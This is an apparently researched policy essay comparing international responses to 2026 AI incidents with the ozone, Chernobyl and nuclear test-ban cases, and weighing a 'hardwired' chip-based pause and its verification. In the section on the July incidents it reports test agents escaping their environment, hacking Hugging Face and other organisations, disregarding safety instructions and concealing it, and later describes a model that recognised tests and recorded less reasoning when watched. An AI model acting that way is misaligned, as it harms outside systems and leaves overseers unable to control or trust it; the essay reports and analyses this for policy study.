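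Governments might quickly agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but largely because the ban would require little of them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans these weapons, however people develop them. Companies could also comply by making their models refuse dangerous requests while continuing to train larger ones. The 1963 test ban allowed something similar, since governments could remove most of the fallout by testing underground and keep developing weapons.

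The causal chain for loss of control is much harder to explain. Developers train a system that can do AI research, the system helps them build more capable ones, and people lose the ability to check or correct the later systems, which then do something that kills people. In the ozone case, the firmest link was the last one, from ultraviolet light to skin cancer. With AI, researchers can measure the growth in capabilities at the start of the chain far better than they can measure the end, so sceptics can accept every measurement and still doubt that anyone will die.

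A familiar image might make up for some of this. Ungar thought that the public understood the ozone layer partly as a shield like those in science fiction. AI has an obvious equivalent in the film *Terminator*, which Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up when a reporter asked him about AI. "People relate to that," he said in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He also said there was nothing he could do to control the technology. Americans who worried about ozone could give up spray cans, but avoiding chatbots does little to affect how a company trains its next model.

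### Teenagers and chatbots

Teenagers harmed by chatbots fit Keck and Sikkink's account of a successful campaign almost exactly, because they are vulnerable people who suffered bodily harm, and their families can name the product. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 a couple in California sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son killed himself. It is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death, but parents of both boys testified before the US Senate that September, and legislators acted before the courts had ruled.

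California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October 2025, about a year after the first of these lawsuits. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know to be children to take a break. A New York law with some similar duties took effect that November. In China, rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026).

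So sympathy for victims can produce AI rules within about a year. But the lighter duties passed first, as they did after Chernobyl. On the day Newsom signed the California law, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He argued that the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

None of these rules limits the training of frontier models. They also required no treaty, because a government can protect its own teenagers by regulating products sold in its own country. The United States and China could each act regardless of what the other did.

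Some campaigners have tried to connect the two problems. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, described deaths and delusions linked to AI as "early glimpses of far greater dangers". Its supporters asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The connection is weak, though, because a company can make its chatbot much safer for a distressed 15-year-old without making a future system easier to control. These harms may be stronger evidence about the companies, if they show that companies release products before they understand them.

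Loss of control threatens everybody, so campaigners can't point to a particular victim. Workers are a more promising group to campaign for. Theusch's main worry about AI was that driverless trucks would take his job, and voters want the government to protect workers about as much as they want it to keep AI under human control. Job losses might eventually do more than fear of extinction to make a slowdown popular. But governments could also respond to job losses with retraining, benefits or taxes, and most governments would probably find these easier than stopping the technology.

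### What Americans told pollsters

In the most recent large poll, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

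| View | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Democrats who think so | 76% |
| Republicans who think so | 54% |
| Approve of President Trump's handling of AI | 31% |
| Trust neither party to handle AI well | 39% |

About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Adults under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60, which is surprising if you expect concern to come mainly from non-users.

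These figures don't show that Americans want a treaty. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause that other countries might ignore or that raises the price of something they use. The interviews also began the day after the Security Council meeting, in an unusually busy week for AI news.

These polls also don't show that the July incidents changed many minds. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter rules, commissioned a poll in which 72 percent of American voters preferred slowing down AI development and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. The polls' questions differ too much to measure a trend, but most Americans seem to have been uneasy about the pace for at least three years.

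AI may have come to matter more to the public and to politicians. Burnham took office in July 2026 and told the committee in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since then. His more technically literate colleagues scorned the remark in WhatsApp chats, and he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. In the United States, voters had no clear way to act on their concern. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, so neither party had much to gain from the issue.

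### The incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

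On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Meta reported that its models had hacked another organisation during testing. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had got into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes.

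The incidents were warning shots, but how much danger they revealed is disputed. On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. It concluded that agents had set their own goals, knowingly disregarded safety instructions and concealed it, and that people had neglected basic security. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but recommended several layers of protection like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* quotes a panel member, the Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, as saying that playing up fear does little good.

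Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, took a similar view from a very different political position. He said society was losing control of the companies rather than the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. If they are right, the obvious remedies are fines, liability and enforcing existing laws against hacking. A pause makes more sense if the main problem is agent behaviour that even careful managers could not reliably prevent.

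Experts disagreed about the cause of Chernobyl too. Soviet experts mostly blamed the operators in 1986, and the IAEA's safety advisers didn't give more weight to the reactor's design until 1992. The disagreement didn't delay the conventions, because countries could agree to warn each other about accidents without knowing why the reactor exploded. A pause on AI would depend much more on identifying the cause correctly.

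### How companies and governments responded

The table counts weeks from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

| Date, 2026 | Week | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 2 | The press reports on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Appeal |
| 18 August | 5 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training | Voluntary |
| 12 September | 8 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Appeal and voluntary pledge |
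| 21 September | 10 | Twenty states and the European Commission call for control of frontier AI | Appeal |
| 23 September | 10 | Scientists and executives brief the UN Security Council | Briefing |
| 25 September | 10 | The United States and China announce an incident channel | Political agreement |
| 29 September | 11 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 19 November | 18 | President Trump and President Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Political agreement |
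| 30 November | 20 | Burnham sets out plans for a G20 compact | Proposal |

The signatories of the July letter wanted countries to coordinate in building tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The US government was already holding back some models, mostly without published rules, so a government can evidently delay a model even without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had restricted some frontier systems and selectively released others, and Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

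Companies made bigger concessions than governments did in the first weeks. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) and OpenAI's account. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after another agent evaded its restrictions, and then shelved the release of a new model. This fits the point in Guest's post that alarm among their leaders may be enough for AI companies to act. But the companies chose which work to pause and can decide when to resume it.

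Amodei's essay called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

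The appeal of 21 September has the clearest connection to the incidents. Its signatories cite AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, who represent 20 states and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

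The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders' text as a call for binding safety measures, which is a generous reading. The text calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It says UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. It does not mention a pause or a treaty. Two days earlier, Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

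At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman also wanted incidents reported and classified quickly. Both proposals resemble the 1986 Early Notification Convention, whose negotiators had to define a reportable accident before they could require anyone to report it.

When the United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents, they had not yet defined what counted as one. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, wondered whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Such a channel is needed because if American AI agents got into a Chinese power grid, Washington might struggle to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The agreement also set up a wider dialogue, which was to meet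 by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Four days after the agreement, Trump and six companies signed a legally nonbinding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human decision. This was a modest step, since Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Both governments promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip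 row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

### The incidents beside Chernobyl

The July incidents meet far fewer of the conditions than Chernobyl did.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Incidents of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate harm | Yes | Yes, but slight |
| Health linkage | Yes | No |
| Sympathetic target | Yes | No |
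| Affordable remedy | Yes, for warnings | Yes for reporting incidents, no for a pause |
| Ready institution | Yes | Partly |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Clear who did it, disputed why |
| Cross-border harm | Yes | Slight |

The main victim was a software company, and most people would never have noticed the attack if nobody had announced it. People outside the Soviet Union also learned about the Chernobyl fallout in 1986 from instruments and officials, but they then had to decide whether to let their children drink milk.

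The entry for institutions is a judgement call. Since August 2025 the UN has had a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel produced its brief within ten weeks of the disclosure. But neither body is comparable to the IAEA, whose board could order a draft treaty from a staff that knew both the technology and the law.

Cross-border harm may be the most important difference. The companies involved were all American, so the United States could regulate them alone. The governments that signed the September appeal need the United States to act, because most of them have no frontier developers to regulate, but it doesn't need them in the same way. After Chernobyl, by contrast, every country with a reactor or a neighbour with one could gain from a shared duty to warn.

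The timing differs just as much. In 1986 the IAEA's board ordered the drafting of the treaties 25 days after the Chernobyl explosion. Experts approved the texts 16 weeks after the explosion, and governments adopted them after 22. On 4 December 2026, 20 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, no international body had a mandate to draft a treaty on frontier AI.

But the gap is smaller for the duty to warn alone. The United States and China announced their incident channel in the tenth week, much sooner after the crisis than governments adopted the notification convention in 1986. The channel covers only two countries, and neither has published binding obligations, but most frontier developers are in those two countries. It is also unclear how much the July attack contributed to the agreement. China's foreign ministry said the "next exchange" on AI would take place in November, which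 suggests that the two governments were already talking.

Three Mile Island is probably a closer comparison than Chernobyl, because it also did little physical harm and exposed failures in one country's oversight of its own industry. AI companies' 2026 pledges to let in outside evaluators and auditors resemble the inspections that American power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Those inspections became permanent, but it isn't clear that AI companies will keep their pledges once attention fades.

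### Too small a shock, or an unfinished response

One interpretation of these months is that the shock was too small to make governments accept real limits. The attack injured nobody, and Trump continued to oppose restrictions. Even the most worried governments asked only for testing and reports. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". On this interpretation, governments will accept real limits only after an incident that kills people.

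The evidence for that last step is poor. Covid-19 killed millions, and governments still haven't finished the pandemic agreement. A deadly AI incident would involve the victims and the link to health that were missing in July, but governments would still have to give up just as much to pause. The incident might also be a case of misuse, such as criminals attacking a hospital, and attention would then go to the criminals and the hospital's defences.

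The other reading is that the incidents began a process that is still under way. When experts and former leaders launched the Red Lines appeal in September 2025, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* compared such efforts to "screaming into the void". A year later, serving heads of government issued their own appeal, and executives of the companies concerned asked at the Security Council for oversight. After the ozone hole was reported, too, almost nothing binding had happened by the fifth month, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in the 28th.

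Burnham's plan is the clearest sign that the process is continuing. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, a little over 16 months after the Hugging Face disclosure. His four safeguards are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute expects to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. According to enikos.gr, officials will probably begin with private talks, and one source described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing.

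The model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who used it to coordinate the response to the financial crisis. Brown held his summit less than seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, while every major economy was losing money. Burnham will have to keep governments interested for more than twice as long, over a harm most of them have not yet felt. He has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit to act. Spielkamp similarly objects to global agreements because they take years to negotiate while the companies carry on.

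Attention had not faded by early December, though Kingdon would have expected it to after a single event. This slightly supports the second reading. But since the summer's incidents, further escapes, cyberattacks and faster progress in AI had added to the alarm. If the G20 agrees on something in 2027, it will be hard to say which of these events to count from when measuring how quickly it acted.

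The two readings also apply to different policies. Governments do seem to have begun acting on testing and incident reports, the less demanding duties that came first after Chernobyl. They have done much less toward a pause. Neither the September appeal nor Burnham's four safeguards include a limit on training, so companies could still build larger models even if both succeeded completely.

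## Where AI differs: substitutes, rivalry and verification

A limit on training would restrain a profitable industry because of harm that mostly lies in the future. Governments did that once before, with CFCs, and people who want an AI treaty often reason from that case. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lists the Montreal Protocol among the hard agreements that rival powers have managed to reach. Gan notes that a pause between the two leading AI powers would also have few players and a large shared stake. Written out in full, the argument from ozone to AI has four premises:

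1. A few producers carry out the dangerous activity, so a few governments can stop it.
2. The danger threatens all of those governments' citizens, whoever causes it.
3. Each country can give up the activity at a tolerable cost.
4. Each country can check that the others have given it up.

These were all roughly true of CFCs by 1990. The argument also assumes that a treaty can survive some cheating, an assumption the ozone negotiators had little reason to examine.

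### Few producers, with more to lose

The premise about producers applies well to AI. Thirteen companies founded the joint programmes to test CFC replacements, and probably no more than thirteen train frontier models today. The raw materials for CFCs were ordinary industrial chemicals, whereas AI chips come from a very narrow supply chain. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss.

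But AI producers have much more at stake than CFC producers did. CFCs were not especially profitable for DuPont, which sold many other things. Anthropic sells only AI, and its revenue reportedly passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). On the Monday after Amodei called for a slowdown, shares fell 3 percent at Nvidia, 6 percent at Intel and 11 percent at SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a pause would cost, especially since OpenAI had just ruled out a stock market listing that year, which may explain part of SoftBank's fall. Still, a government that ordered a pause would face many more worried investors than the ozone negotiators did.

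A small group of producers also invites suspicion. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the same article, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want to shape regulation to keep competitors out. According to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, Trump's adviser David Sacks told the companies that if they really wanted to slow down, they should do it without asking permission. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its own listing days before it raised the idea of a pause in June. European officials suspected DuPont of similar motives in 1987 but signed the Montreal Protocol anyway, perhaps because the case against CFCs did not depend on DuPont's word. Much of the evidence about frontier models, by contrast, comes from the companies that build them.

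### A danger that governments dispute

If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, the harm would probably cross borders, so in that sense countries share the danger. But governments act on dangers they believe in. The ozone negotiators mostly agreed on what a thinner ozone layer would do to people, while governments today dispute whether the harm from AI would occur. Trump says the warnings describe things that will not happen, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

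Even full agreement about the danger might not be enough to bring about a pause. Nobody wanted CFCs for their effect on ozone, but the abilities that make an AI system dangerous, such as finding flaws in software or doing research unaided, are often the ones that make it worth building. A leader could therefore accept every warning and still want to build such a system first.

### No replacement refrigerant

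The same overlap explains why frontier AI has no equivalent of HFC-134a. People who bought refrigerators didn't care which gas kept their food cold, so chemists could switch to one without chlorine. A company that trains a frontier model wants it to be more capable than the last one, and nobody knows how to provide the extra capability without the danger. Better safety research might one day make that possible, but AI researchers have nothing comparable to the list of main candidates that chemists had for replacing CFCs in 1987.

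Ordinary users would lose much less than developers, at least at first. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Joel Brookhart of the research company SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause would slow the industry's growth, but not by much. That is plausible for a year or two. Over ten years, though, users would miss out on many improvements, including any medical discoveries that better models would have led to, and nobody can reliably estimate the value of those.

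The sums committed are also much larger than in the ozone case. The EPA expected CFC controls to cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars (somewhat over $60 billion today), spread over many years. The largest data-centre companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to The Brussels Times. Their data centres could still run existing models during a pause, so they would keep some value, but many of the lenders presumably expected better models.

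### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which is meant to stop the development of new AI models while letting people keep using existing ones. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

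AI companies use chips mainly for training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, so even a large number could not train a new model efficiently. In one version, the manufacturer would build an approved model's design and numbers permanently into the circuit.

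Governments would also have to find and register nearly all existing training chips, check that owners used them only for inference, and retire them as the new chips arrived. The pause would last about ten years.

Chips built for a single model already exist, but they have limited appeal because better models soon replace the one they run. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue in Mint that a pause would remove this drawback. The agreement would therefore help create a market for these substitute chips, much as the ozone treaty seems to have brought new refrigerants to market years sooner. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared work.

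The plan's main technical weakness is that inference can also advance AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained below a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations can reach frontier-level performance if its user runs it with more computation. The user can sample many answers, let the model reason for longer, or combine several models. Inference-only chips would make these methods cheaper. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time, so halting only training might not have prevented the attack. Inspectors could reduce this risk by auditing the largest computing jobs and limiting how long agents work on their own. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends both measures for AI research. But these measures would involve officials in the everyday use of AI, which the plan was supposed to leave alone.

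Delay makes AI harder to restrict. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can safely permit inference on today's models, but would have to monitor inference closely, even on small clusters of chips, once a catastrophically dangerous model existed. Preventing such a model from being trained would be far less burdensome. The ozone negotiators could agree to a modest cut and deepen it as substitutes improved, but governments that wait to restrict AI may have more to control.

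The plan also assumes that the United States and China each want to pause and need only proof that the other is doing so. Holliday said political willingness might be the hardest part.

### Why Washington and Beijing refuse

Trump mainly argues that the United States has to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China, and that whoever wins in AI wins overall. He also says American law already punishes companies for dangerous products. In a pause, the United States would give up its lead in exchange for a promise from China.

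China has a different reason to refuse, because it is behind. The Brussels Times argues that Chinese developers are closing the gap and that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opponents blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. A slowdown now would keep China behind just as these advantages began to matter. Amodei's essay also gave Chinese officials explicit grounds for suspicion, because it paired pacing with tighter export controls and said the democracies' lead should be "as large as possible". The Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

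The ozone negotiators answered a similar complaint from China and India with a ten-year delay and a fund. The closest equivalent for AI would be to let companies that are behind catch up to the leader's level and stop there, an option that *AI breakout time* mentions. That would be fairer to China, but the United States would have to accept losing its lead.

The American fear may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American advances. These companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data months later at a lower price. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too.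 ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. There is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain by copying, but if the estimate is roughly right, the United States has less reason to refuse a slowdown and less need for a treaty before starting one.

### What each gains by restraining the other

American AI companies have a smaller version of the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes executives who think a slowdown may be necessary but can't risk slowing down alone. The usual reply, for both companies and countries, is that an agreement also stops the rival. If two rival countries both pause, each keeps its position, spends less on development, and faces a lower risk of catastrophe.

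Gan's model sets out when that is enough. Each country could still gain by advancing in secret, so the two have to pay for monitoring that makes cheating unattractive. A pause can hold as long as

cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ the smaller of the two countries' gains from pausing

This condition gets harder to meet over time because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A country six months behind the leader would then need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years in. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs. In Gan's main example, the cost exceeds the gain once the catch-up time falls below about seven months.

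| Assumption | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan's results are less precise than their decimals suggest. Several inputs come from a scenario, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A government that put the chance at 1 percent would expect to gain far less from a pause, so it would pay for far less monitoring.

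The comparison between cases is more useful than the figures. None of these durations comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would stop in 2035 and restart in 2040. The hardwired pause should last longer than Gan's example because factories would stop adding training chips. Letting China catch up would make the deal fairer, but it would shorten the pause and could make it harder to police. Gan calculates that a country six months behind, but with as much computing capacity as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

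Racing also remains a stable outcome in the model, even when both countries would be better off pausing. Staying out of the ozone treaty could have been stable in the same way. The ozone negotiators avoided that outcome partly because the United States wanted to cut its own CFC use regardless of what other countries did, whereas no major AI power has taken that position on AI training.

### Detecting a training run

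The Montreal Protocol relies mostly on governments to report their own production and trade, but independent scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. A year later, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

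Nuclear explosions are even harder to hide. They shake the ground, and many release radioactive particles. Foreign instruments detected North Korea's first test, in 2006, even though it was smaller than one kiloton.

| | CFC production | Nuclear explosion | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others can detect | Gas that stays in the air for decades | Shock waves, often radioactive particles | A large building that uses power and gives off heat |
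| What might be confused with it | Leaks from old equipment | Small earthquakes | Inference on existing models |
| What a cheater needs | A small factory | Nuclear material and a test site | At present, around 100,000 chips for months |

A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating, so inspectors would have to count the chips and check how people use them. The scale of frontier training makes this easier. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI does. Chips this expensive leave records when companies make them, sell them and claim them against tax. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also uses the figure of 100,000 chips and says it is quite possible for governments to find and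 monitor every relevant data centre.

Finding the large data centres would not reveal all the research, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a developer who works out a forbidden method on a small secret cluster, then uses it in a larger, declared training run. Reviewers could look for unfamiliar methods in declared runs, but they would miss anything that stayed on secret chips. Fithian also says the tools for checking how people use chips will take time to become reliable.

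Inspectors may also learn too much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the technical methods of verification but deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could be serious. An inspector at a CFC factory would have found few secrets of military value, whereas one in a data centre might see customers' data, military work or the model itself. The test ban negotiators avoided Soviet fears of spying by banning only the tests they could detect from a distance, but governments can't verify limits on AI training that way. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not this loss of secrecy, and so probably underestimates the burden of monitoring.

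### Scarce chips and better algorithms

How long governments can rely on counting chips depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that needs C calculations now will need, after t years,

C ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years, a fixed threshold would allow a model that once needed 27 times as much computation. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations, a permitted run three years from now could match what 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations achieve today, which is about nine times what DeepSeek used for V3.

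The same arithmetic applies to the number of chips a cheater would have to hide. The table starts from 100,000 chips for a model like GPT-6 Astra and assumes the same type of chip and length of training throughout. The last column is for a model that would need 100 times as much computation today.

| Years into the pause | Chips to match Astra | Chips for 100 times Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
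| 0 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| 3 | 3,700 | 370,000 |
| 5 | 410 | 41,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 170 |

The bottom row is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. Researchers made past efficiency gains while they had a growing supply of chips for experiments, and a pause would take many of those chips away. But the problem remains even if efficiency improves much more slowly. At 50% a year, a model like Astra would need about 1,700 chips after ten years. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that how long a pause could last depends on this rate, and that cheating could become easier to hide.

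Control of the chip supply would therefore give governments some years in which cheating is difficult. To keep it difficult after that, they would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters, or restrict research. The Montreal Protocol never had this problem, because a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987.

### When one violation is enough

The illegal CFC-11 barely delayed the recovery of the ozone layer. Many whale populations have also grown since the 1980s, although Norway, Iceland and Japan continued whaling. In both cases the result depends on everyone's combined actions, so a few violators do limited damage.

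In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett distinguishes problems like these from ones whose outcome depends on the weakest participant. His example of the second kind is smallpox eradication, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that still had it. Suppose ten equally important countries each make an effort between 0 and 1. Nine make a full effort and one makes none.

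if total effort matters: (9 × 1 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.9

if the weakest participant decides: the smallest of the ten = 0

A ban on superintelligence looks more like the smallpox case. If one uncontrolled system could cause a global catastrophe, compliance by every other country would not prevent it. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since governments ratified it. The treaty's supporters can reply that many people feared far more would, but four violations of a superintelligence ban would be a disaster if one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

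The comparison with smallpox goes too far in one respect, because most violations of an AI treaty would not create a superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a model slightly above the limit would probably get a slightly better model. Other governments could stop the project if they found it early enough, so the risk depends on how long a violator needs to reach something dangerous. *AI breakout time* takes this idea from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Some cheating could be tolerable while the breakout time was long, but Gan's model and the efficiency estimates both suggest that this time would shrink.

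The incentives are also worse than they were for smallpox. The last countries with the disease wanted to get rid of it, and others were willing to help pay. The last country still training frontier models would expect to gain an advantage over the countries that had stopped.

### Whether a pause would do harm

Some critics think a pause would be a mistake even if governments could enforce it. Many of their arguments come from a 2023 debate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the participants couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible, or whether it would help.

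The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that researchers make AI safer by trying methods on capable models and seeing what fails. If developers stopped building such models, safety researchers would have to rely more on theory, which in her view had produced little in earlier years. She also expected a pause to move research to countries outside the agreement and to the developers who cared least about safety.

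Supporters can answer that researchers haven't finished studying the models they already have. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Researchers could work on both problems for years without a more powerful model. But this evidence also partly supports Belrose, because nobody could have studied these problems in Astra before OpenAI built it. The scientific preserves in the hardwired plan might help, although they would bring back some of the risk the pause was meant to avoid.

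Her worry about other countries applies most when only a few states pause. If both the United States and China joined an agreement and chip supplies were controlled, a developer who wanted to move would have few places to go. That protection would weaken as training required fewer chips.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett worries that a temporary pause might never end. Governments and scientists soon lifted some past moratoriums, such as the 1974 one on combining DNA from different organisms, while others became permanent bans. The whaling moratorium, for example, outlasted its planned review. Barnett thinks the longer an AI pause lasted, the larger the jump in capabilities people would expect when it ended, so they might keep extending it. He considers an indefinite pause much worse than a brief one and probably harmful overall.

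The hardwired pause would address part of this problem. If governments retired the old training chips, companies would have no large stock of them to switch on when the pause ended, so any jump would be smaller at first. Algorithms would still improve during the pause, however, and rebuilding the factories' capacity to make training chips would take time, which might become a reason to delay the restart. Another drawback of a long pause would be the increasing surveillance of small clusters, which a government could misuse.

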